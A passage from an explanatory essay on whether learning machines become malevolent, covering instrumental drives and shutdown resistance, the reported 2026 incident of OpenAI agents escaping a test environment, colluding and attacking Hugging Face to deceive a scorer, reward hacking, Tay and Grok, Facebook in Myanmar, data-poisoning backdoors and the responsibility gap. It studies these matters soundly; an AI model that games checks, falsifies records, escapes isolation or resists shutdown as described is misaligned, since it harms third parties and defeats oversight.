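Several prominent scientists have argued that fears of malevolent machines project human drives onto them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and gave social species such as ours an impulse to dominate. Machines did not evolve that way, they argued, and intelligence alone creates neither drive. The psychologist Steven Pinker also distinguished intelligence from motivation in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that people who feared malevolent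 AI were confusing progress on particular tasks with progress towards machines with a will of their own. He thought it a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years.

These claims are consistent with Hawking's remark, since both sides reject the idea of a machine that hates people. In a later answer to a biologist, Hawking said we shouldn't assume that AI systems will have the goals of evolved creatures. He said a designed machine could in principle have any goals.

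The disagreement begins with Hawking's next claim. Citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he argued that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve almost any other goal. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Each step is an intended means, because the robot could skip it if it were sure to happen anyway. The robot would resist being switched off even if it had no survival instinct.

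A machine will resist being switched off only if it can influence whether that happens and if being switched off would affect how well it does by its own measure. A spam filter fails the first condition because it cannot influence whether somebody switches it off. A machine that meets both conditions might still not resist, if its objective gave enough weight to obeying the people in charge or if it had never learned that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task.

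In a public exchange in 2019, LeCun pointed out that the coffee robot no longer has a reason to stay switched on once the coffee has arrived. He also thought engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more safeguards later. Pinker found it hard to believe that people clever enough to build such a machine would put it in control of the world without testing it.

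The two sides do disagree, but mostly about what a machine's makers would do. Hawking and Yudkowsky feared that makers would get a powerful machine's objective wrong, while LeCun and Pinker expected them to notice and fix it. Composer and the flattering version of GPT-4o give some support to both expectations. In each case the makers chose a faulty reward, though they had every reason to choose a good one, and then corrected it. Neither product could do much to prevent the correction, so these examples are weak evidence about a machine that could.

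### If every unintended harm counts

The argument from indifference has a weakness. If any technology with harmful unintended effects is unsafe, it is hard to think of a safe one. Cars and cattle farming, for example, contribute to climate change, but neither is an AI problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, raise this objection to existing definitions of misalignment, the gap between the goal people give a machine and what they really want. They conclude that a useful definition has to separate strategic harms from what they call agnostic ones.

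Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a machine strategic if changing the world is part of how it improves its score. An agnostic machine learns to fit the world as it finds it, and any harm comes later, when people use it. Netflix's recommendation system was agnostic because it learned from records of what people had watched, and binge viewing developed only after the system launched. The researchers prove that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic. The learner's choices cannot alter the examples it has to fit, so it gains nothing by influencing the world.

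They illustrate the strategic kind with a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning on the road. The cars' reward is

R = c₁ × safety + c₂ × usefulness + c₃ × comfort

where the c's are weights. Safety is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. Usefulness is minus the average amount by which the car falls short of the speed limit, and comfort is minus the average jerkiness of the ride. No term can be greater than zero, so zero is the best possible total. A car that picks up passengers has to slow down, stop and start again, which costs it points. An empty car cruising on a motorway at the speed limit scores almost zero. In their story, all the cars stop one day, the puzzled passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive away.

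Locking the doors is a means, because the cars would have no reason to do it if the passengers stayed outside anyway. Anyone watching would at least see that something had gone wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more worried about a chatbot that aims to make people happy and learns from its conversations. It might learn that less intelligent people are happier and gradually encourage its users to become less intelligent. It could be a generation before anyone noticed.

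Their distinction between agnostic and strategic machines is useful, but they go too far when they call agnostic machines safe. The pneumonia model was agnostic in their sense, yet it could have killed patients. The distinction is more useful for choosing precautions than for judging how dangerous a machine is. An extra check may be enough to catch an agnostic machine's errors, but a strategic machine may learn to evade the check if that raises its score.

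The balance between the two kinds has also changed. In 2020, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the overwhelming majority of machine-learning systems in use were agnostic. They warned against training a product on data, releasing it, and then letting it learn from experience under a reward that the company keeps private. Cursor trains Composer on live use, which comes close to this, although Cursor has publicly described some of the reward.

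### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model, which ran about 95% of the agents later involved. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began exchanging messages, got out of the test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week later.

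The agents worked towards the break-in for days, and many of them wrote down their reasons, so this was not a breakdown like the one in Tempe.

#### What training had taught them

OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the agents' actions unintended and traces them partly to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way to copy the hidden original. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent took control of parts of the computer it was not supposed to touch and changed the time from there. Both agents earned a reward, and training then made such behaviour more likely.

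OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Most of it was ordinary, such as finding answers on public websites. During one of the runs, the agents also probed off-limits systems more often. OpenAI notes that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. The agents had also learned to cooperate through an official messaging tool and, in rare cases, to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off.

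The test made the problem worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board. This fits the invented coding example, where cheating spreads fastest when honest work rarely succeeds.

OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and nobody outside the company has checked this part of its account. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, did not examine how training produced it. The explanation is still quite convincing, because it includes specific rewarded examples and a measured rise over time. But it does not establish how much of the attack came from training rather than from the impossible tasks or the influence of other agents.

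#### What the agents were after

OpenAI says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating.

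To examine motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
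| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do the analysis, and warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight. The broad conclusion is better supported because it also fits the messages the agents exchanged and the projects they spent most of their time on.

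#### Whether they knew it was out of bounds

ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness in one target program. Wijk and colleagues searched a smaller sample of transcripts for whether agents recognised that they were going beyond this task. They found that agents often did, and found none that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

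At least one agent described what another was doing to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another took part but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it judged the ethical risks too great. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the other agent dropped the plan. Such restraint was rare. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

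The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer, even trying to falsify the records of their own actions. They made much less effort to deceive people. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report gives a typical example of the worst cases found, in which an agent attached a misleading description to malicious code.

#### How much intent was there?

Ward and colleagues' test is to consider what the agents would have done if they could have had the benefit of the attack without carrying it out. The check they were trying to defeat did not exist. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read their records, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. If they had known this, most would have lost their main stated reason for breaking in. The break-in therefore looks like harm chosen as a means. The trouble and expense it caused Hugging Face did not help the agents' scores, so both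 are better described as side effects that the agents disregarded. None of the motives in the table is a wish to hurt Hugging Face.

This is an inference, because nobody has rerun the episode with agents given accurate information about the scorer. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. A model's written reasoning may also not accurately reflect how it arrives at its actions. Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help them and were just looking for something useful. Like the agent with its spare keys, they may have collected access because doing so had often helped in training.

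The incident is unusually direct evidence in the dispute over drives. As Omohundro predicted, many agents sought resources useful for many purposes, such as login credentials and access to more computers. But they showed little sign of a general drive to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would likely end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One believed its own task was already lost and reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational. Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence does not automatically bring a survival instinct, but the agents broke into another company's systems without one.

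The part of the dispute that concerns the makers looks less settled. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This supports LeCun's view that engineers can restrain such behaviour, at least in today's models. But OpenAI had left those protections out of the July test to measure what the models could do, and it had missed earlier warnings. In late June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the activity.

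## What do malicious and careless people add?

Nobody wanted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but some people do set out to make machines cause harm, and many more are careless with them. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was an early attempt to sort out how systems become dangerous. It classified them by when they became dangerous (before or after release) and by whether the cause was someone's intent, a mistake, the environment or a change the system made to itself.

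Sorting by timing is useful because timing affects who can do the damage. Sabotaging a system before release usually takes access to the project, which a programmer, a tester or even a janitor might have. After release, any user may be able to lie to it. The causes are harder to separate. Bad data falls under "on purpose" both before release, when somebody plants it, and after release, when somebody feeds false information to the finished system. But Yampolskiy listed the case of IBM's Watson, which learned to swear from bad data, under changes originating in the system itself. "Environment" covers cosmic rays and signals from aliens, but not the machine's users. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most problems fit more than one category.

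Slattery and colleagues based their own taxonomy on this one because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. For misdirected learning, it also helps to ask whether a person controls the machine's inputs, training, instructions or deployment. Deployment covers where the machine runs, what it may do and who watches it. "Mistake" should also be divided into indifference, where someone ignores a warning, and good-faith error, where someone tries to do the right thing and fails.

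| What the person controls | Ill will | Indifference | Good-faith error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Users feed a chatbot racist remarks so that it will repeat them | Someone reports newsletters as spam and doesn't care what the filter learns | Campaigners put peace stickers on hateful posts, and the feed counts them as approval |
| Training | A contractor plants bad examples in the data | A company keeps rewarding engagement after warnings of violence | A manufacturer trains an algorithm to predict cost instead of medical need |
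| Instructions | A spy tells an agent to break into a company | A manager demands results and ignores how the agent gets them | An engineer accidentally restores old instructions |
| Deployment | A fraudster sets up a chatbot to deceive customers | A law firm lets its filter delete mail, against advice | A hospital uses predictions about patients in intensive care to decide whom to send home |

People can move between columns. A company that makes an honest mistake becomes indifferent if it hears about the mistake and carries on. But the machine learns the same way in each column, because its update rule doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

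### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Its website said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours it was repeating racist remarks and then producing its own. BBC's *Tay* reports that the chatbot also denied the Holocaust and that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

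A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and he took responsibility for not foreseeing it. PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases and that it had then added them to its vocabulary.

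Tay learned after release if it later used users' phrases with other people, but if it only repeated what users dictated, it was following instructions. eWeek reported that Tay went on to produce remarks of its own, which suggests that it learned, but Microsoft's statements don't settle the matter. Tay also didn't seem to adopt consistent views, since one of its posts said it loved feminism. The case is good evidence that hostile users can quickly make a chatbot offensive. It is weaker evidence of how they do so, although people often cite it as the standard example of a machine that learned racism from the internet.

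In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought back old instructions affecting how Grok interpreted X users' posts. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, xAI said Grok then gave unethical or controversial opinions in order to engage users. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI afterwards removed the old code, reworked the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

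xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, Grok had not learned anything new, because its parameters had stayed the same and it was echoing posts that it read at the time. The same model behaved very differently once it had different instructions for handling its inputs.

Tay's attackers were trying to influence Tay, whereas most of the people whose extremist posts shaped Grok's answers were presumably writing for other people. They may have been malicious, but their posts influenced Grok because of xAI's mistake.

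Elon Musk, who owns xAI, put more emphasis on users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so open to manipulation. Both explanations could be true, since users can exploit a chatbot that already has bad instructions, but they come from people with an interest in the answer. xAI had some reason to be careful, because Grok had posted unfounded claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa two months earlier.

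### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. Malice was plainly involved. It is harder to determine the contribution of Facebook's feed, which had learned to show people what they would engage with.

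The UN mission said that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. Amnesty International cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that hundreds of military personnel had run troll accounts and pages about news and celebrities, filling them with inflammatory posts timed for peak hours. The digital rights researcher Victoire Rio found that the military and a Buddhist nationalist group, Ma Ba Tha, also used clickbait headlines, asked readers for likes and shares, and tagged many accounts in their posts. The propagandists could do all this without access to Facebook's algorithm, because they only had to supply the kind of post it promoted.

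People who opposed the hatred may have helped to spread it. In July 2014, a false rumour on Facebook that two Muslim men had committed rape set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Facebook then supported a local peace campaign by creating stickers that users could put on hateful posts. Campaigners noticed that the posts became more visible, because the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying them. This account rests on the campaigners' observations, not on Facebook's data, but it fits a 2019 internal memo, according to which a comment expressing hatred of a post could count in the post's favour.

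Facebook itself contributed mostly through inaction. Amnesty International documents repeated warnings to the company between 2012 and 2017, some of which activists delivered in person at its California headquarters. In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. The UN mission called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective", though it said the response had improved in the months before its report.

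The company accepted some of this. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, wrote on Facebook's behalf that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By the time Warofka wrote, it had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages as reviewers. Its own systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. This improvement suggests that the company could have done more earlier. But the percentage covers only posts that Facebook found or somebody reported. An internal document from July 2019 estimated that the company took action against about 2% of the hate speech across the whole platform.

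Warofka's note introduced BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Facebook commissioned and paid for the assessment, but BSR, a non-profit consultancy, kept editorial control. The assessment found links between posts and violence but said the relationship was not fully understood. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the press read the assessment as an admission of guilt, perhaps because of Warofka's note, and that the text itself gives a different picture.

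Amnesty International goes much further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms substantially contributed to the atrocities. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the role of propaganda and inaction. One member of the UN mission told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. The internal documents that later leaked mostly concern other countries or later years. The most direct one describes a 2020 staff investigation of a video by Wirathu, a prominent anti-Rohingya monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018. Staff found that more than 70% of the video's views came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they played something else, as Fortune (2022) also reports. That shows amplification of one video three years after the worst violence. Together with later audits of Twitter, which found that engagement ranking favoured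 hostile posts, it makes amplification in 2017 likely, but nobody seems to have measured it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Amnesty International that it could not discuss the period before 2017 because of lawsuits.

Propaganda can do enormous harm without a learning machine. Amnesty International cites a study of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which found that killings were 65% to 77% higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred than in villages that could not. A radio transmitter sends everyone the same programme and can't learn from their reactions, whereas a ranking algorithm can find the people most likely to respond to a message. But the Rwandan result is a reason not to assume that Myanmar would have been peaceful with a different feed.

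### A few hundred documents

People corrupted Tay by talking to the finished product, but attackers can also corrupt a model much earlier by poisoning its training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, and anyone can publish a web page. Past research had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

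Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish.

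The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had clearly got worse. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Some earlier experiments had poisoned 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

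The spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their percentage of the training data. If users report 250 messages that each consist of the same rare word, and the learning rate is 0.02, the filter will give that word alone an 82% probability of being spam. A million other messages would not change this if none of them contained the word, because the filter adjusts only the weights of words it sees. A language model's parameters are not each tied to a single word, so ordinary text could in principle have removed the backdoor, but in these experiments it mostly didn't.

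Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test could miss the backdoor.

The results are limited because the largest model was small compared with today's leading commercial ones, and the behaviours were simple. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that normally follows, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a developer's training data, and that the developer can inspect those documents after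 the attacker has chosen them. The study therefore does not show that anyone can take over a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages, but it is evidence that training a model on more text does not by itself make it safer from poisoning.

If 250 documents contained the same pattern by accident, they should have the same effect. But an attacker can make the pattern consistent and tie it to a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and accidental errors rarely have either feature.

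People can also misuse a model that has learned nothing wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the group got Claude Code to help partly by pretending that the work was legitimate security testing.

### Trusting a machine too much

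People can misuse a model through carelessness. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. It generated several court decisions that did not exist, and he cited them in a brief. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. When he asked it whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered yes. The model had learned what legal citations look like, but that didn't teach it which cases exist.

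The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He did not treat the whole episode as an innocent mistake, because the lawyers kept defending the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. Their case belongs in more than one column of the table because it began with a misunderstanding but their later conduct was worse.

Trusting a machine in good faith can become more dangerous as the machine improves. Suppose a clerk checks every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time, and catches 95% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and 5 of those get past the clerk. The office then buys a system that is right 99% of the time, and the clerk stops checking. Now all 10 wrong answers in every 1,000 get through, twice as many as before, even though the new system makes a tenth as many errors.

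The clerk could have tested the new system conscientiously and still been misled. If its errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that its first 50 answers are all correct. The old system would have passed the same test only about once in 200 attempts. Even a long run of correct answers is reassuring only for questions like those already asked. The pneumonia model, for example, was accurate only while patients received the usual care.

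### Is the real problem bad people?

Yampolskiy thought that deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety, because a malicious designer can build in every fault that could arise by accident and add others. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), repeats that a deliberately malevolent AI would be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. In a more popular version of this view, machines are only tools and bad people are the real problem.

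A simple calculation shows what is right about it. Imagine a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000. If ordinary users ask a million different questions, they will get about 100 dangerous answers, scattered among people who mostly weren't looking for them. An attacker who tries n questions at random will find at least one that works with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the failure rate, here 0.0001. After 30,000 attempts, the probability is 95%. The attacker can then ask the successful question again whenever a dangerous answer would do the most harm, so for this person the failure rate has gone from one in 10,000 to nearly one in one. An average failure rate says little about safety from someone like that.

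An attacker who keeps trying is therefore likely to find even a rare failure, and can then deliberately repeat it to cause more harm. The attacker can also pick the worst failure rather than the first one found. If the chatbot's makers block one question, the attacker can look for another. Microsoft, for example, prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse but still met one it had not expected.

Even if every attacker disappeared, the million ordinary questions would still produce about 100 dangerous answers. Yampolskiy's argument is about how bad a single malicious system could be, but total harm also depends on how often each kind of failure happens. The health-cost algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients without any attacker, and health systems were using such tools on a huge scale.

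Both the people and the machine contributed to the harm in Myanmar. The feed might still have made people angrier without the military's campaign, but it would not have burned villages. The military would have had its soldiers and its plan even without the feed, and the UN mission found that it had deliberately targeted civilians for decades. The feed probably made it easy to reach millions of people with messages that made violence seem acceptable. Repairing the feed would have helped against both the propagandists and the accident with the stickers.

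Training can lead a machine to choose targets and to persist, though the popular view also assumes that both come only from people who wish others harm. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target the few simulated users who would reward harmful advice, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued for days without any apparent ill will.

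## If nobody intended the harm, whose doing is it?

Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent began granting unjustified refunds without any programmer telling it to, and the customer whose rating prompted this may have been sincere. If the agent had bankrupted a real shop, the owner would have struggled to find anyone to blame. Scientists were arguing about machines like this long before anyone could build one.

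### A teacher who can't see inside

Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind by hand. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does now. He pointed out that using rewards and punishments doesn't require the machine to feel anything.

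Turing was answering an objection he attributed to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a planned mechanical computer in the 1840s. The objection was that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing wrote that in ordinary computing, people aim for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. But the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

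Turing also dealt with the apparent paradox that learning can change a machine's rules even though those rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the US Constitution. In the spam filter, the update rule is like the constitution and the word weights are like ordinary laws. The programmer may know the update rule by heart without knowing what weights the filter has since learned.

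### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, imagined a chess machine that learns from its past games. He thought badly chosen opponents might ruin it, much as the wrong riders can ruin a horse. He also distinguished preferences, which leave room for other behaviour, from constraints, which fix some behaviour permanently. The machine might change without notice into one that did something else unless its makers built in the rules of chess as constraints.

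Wiener compared a learning machine to the genie in the bottle because nothing obliges it to make decisions that people would have made or would accept. But he did not think this excused anybody, and wrote that people who throw their responsibility onto a machine will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

Wiener (1960) gave a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. One of his examples was IBM's work on draughts, the game Samuel's program played. These machines score possible moves by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time they stop playing, work out which weights would best have separated their wins from their losses, and continue with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the machines could clearly beat the people who had programmed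 them.

He accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine does, but worried that they might understand it too late. He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who fall over because they can't sense their body's position, even though their muscles work. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

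Wiener's most serious example was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on war games instead. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. The points are a proxy for what the country wants, as medical costs were for medical need.

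His argument comes to this:

1. A learning machine changes its own policy, so its makers lose track of how it reaches its decisions.
2. It can act faster than they can understand and criticise what it is doing.
3. The purpose they gave it may be only a partial statement of what they want.
4. It may therefore do something disastrous that nobody wanted before anybody knows to stop it.

### Samuel's reply

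Samuel answered in *Science* four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in.
2. A machine proceeds only as its programmer has instructed it.
3. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.
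4. The machine has no will of its own.

Anyone who disagreed, Samuel thought, had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

Wiener had denied Samuel's first premise at the start of his article. He thought people wrongly inferred from it that they could always interfere with a machine they had made. Samuel denied that a machine could be original in the way Wiener described. But their conclusions are compatible, because neither Wiener's four steps nor the bankruptcy of the bottle factory's owner requires the machine to have a will.

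Much of the dispute depends on what "gone in" means. In the formula for learning given earlier, the programmer writes the update rule f and chooses the machine's starting state. The experience τ and the feedback r arrive later, often from strangers. Samuel's premise is true if "gone in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the experience together, but it can then be true without anybody having foreseen the result. If "gone in" means that somebody knowingly put the behaviour there, the premise is false even for a draughts program that finds its own weights.

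"Derived" is similarly ambiguous, because an intention can come from someone else's without that person sharing it. Composer's habit of making invalid tool calls derived from Cursor's intention to raise a score, through rules Cursor had chosen, but it was the opposite of what the engineers wanted.

In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defended a view similar to Samuel's. She argued that machines can't form intentions because they lack a first-person perspective, so they can't be malevolent. Berkich replies in *Machine Intentions* (2018) that her argument treats a program like the plastic disk in a wind-up toy car, whose notches fix the car's route. If the car had an echo locator and a disk that cut its own notches whenever the car met an obstacle, its route would depend on information that no programmer had supplied.

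Berkich uses this to argue that machines might form crude intentions without being conscious. His example is the Mars rovers, which worked out their own routes to places mission control had chosen. His conclusion depends on which philosophical account of intention is right. The toy car more easily supports the modest point that a machine's route can surprise its maker whether or not the machine intends anything.

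Samuel made an exception that people who cite his reply often leave out. He thought machines built as neural networks might be unpredictable, and so potentially dangerous, because nobody would know their internal connections. He saw no threat yet, because the largest networks of the time were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, but he wrote that practical ones would need a much closer look. The most accurate pneumonia models were neural networks, as are today's chatbots, so by his own account his reassurance doesn't extend to them.

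Samuel did not become more sympathetic to Wiener. In comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. But he agreed with the 1952 paper, in which Wiener had attributed the danger of machines to human stupidity and shortcomings. An unused passage in the same file includes a complaint about people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

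Samuel and Wiener had similar views on who should answer for the harm. Samuel traced a machine's apparent intentions back to its programmer, and Wiener did not accept that people could hand their responsibility to a machine. Neither explained why it would be fair to blame someone who could not have known what the machine would learn.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it would often be unfair to hold a learning machine's makers or users responsible for harm it causes. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. But the makers can't predict everything the machine will do after it has learned, and the users can't fully control it. Matthias concluded that society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic,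 or face a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Matthias in effect accepted Turing's point that a learning machine's teacher may not know what is happening inside it, and Wiener's that people may lose control of it. He used both to attack the assumption that people remain responsible anyway. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that it would be unethical to use an autonomous weapon in war if nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime it committed.

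People don't have to foresee a particular harm to be responsible for it. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, or when, but he knows it may bite someone. Similarly, a company that rewards an agent for customer ratings can't predict which refund will teach the agent the wrong lesson, but it can predict that customers will like getting refunds.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there is no gap in responsibility. Anyone who was at fault, for instance by releasing the machine without adequate tests, is responsible for the harm. If nobody was at fault, the harm was blameless, like many accidents. They think the real problem is a gap in control. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility includes more than blame. Someone who did not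 foresee an outcome can still owe an explanation or a change in practice.

These replies seem mostly right, at least for familiar kinds of failure. They also imply that people become more responsible for a failure as researchers publish more about it. In 2015, the manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm could plausibly say it had not realised what predicting cost would do to Black patients. A company that made the same choice after Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 paper would have a much weaker excuse. The same has been true since April 2025 for companies whose chatbots flatter users.

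The case for a gap is stronger where many people each contribute a little. One company trains a model, another builds an agent on it, a shop sets the agent to work, and customers rate it. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. If so, it may be correct that nobody is to blame for the harm, but the shopkeeper has still lost money, and a philosophical account of blame doesn't determine who should pay.

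### Paying without blame

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, so it did not need to decide how the chatbot worked and made no finding about it. The error may therefore not have been a learned one.

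Moffatt won by showing negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence requires no malice, and no intention to cause harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known way of thinking about it in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

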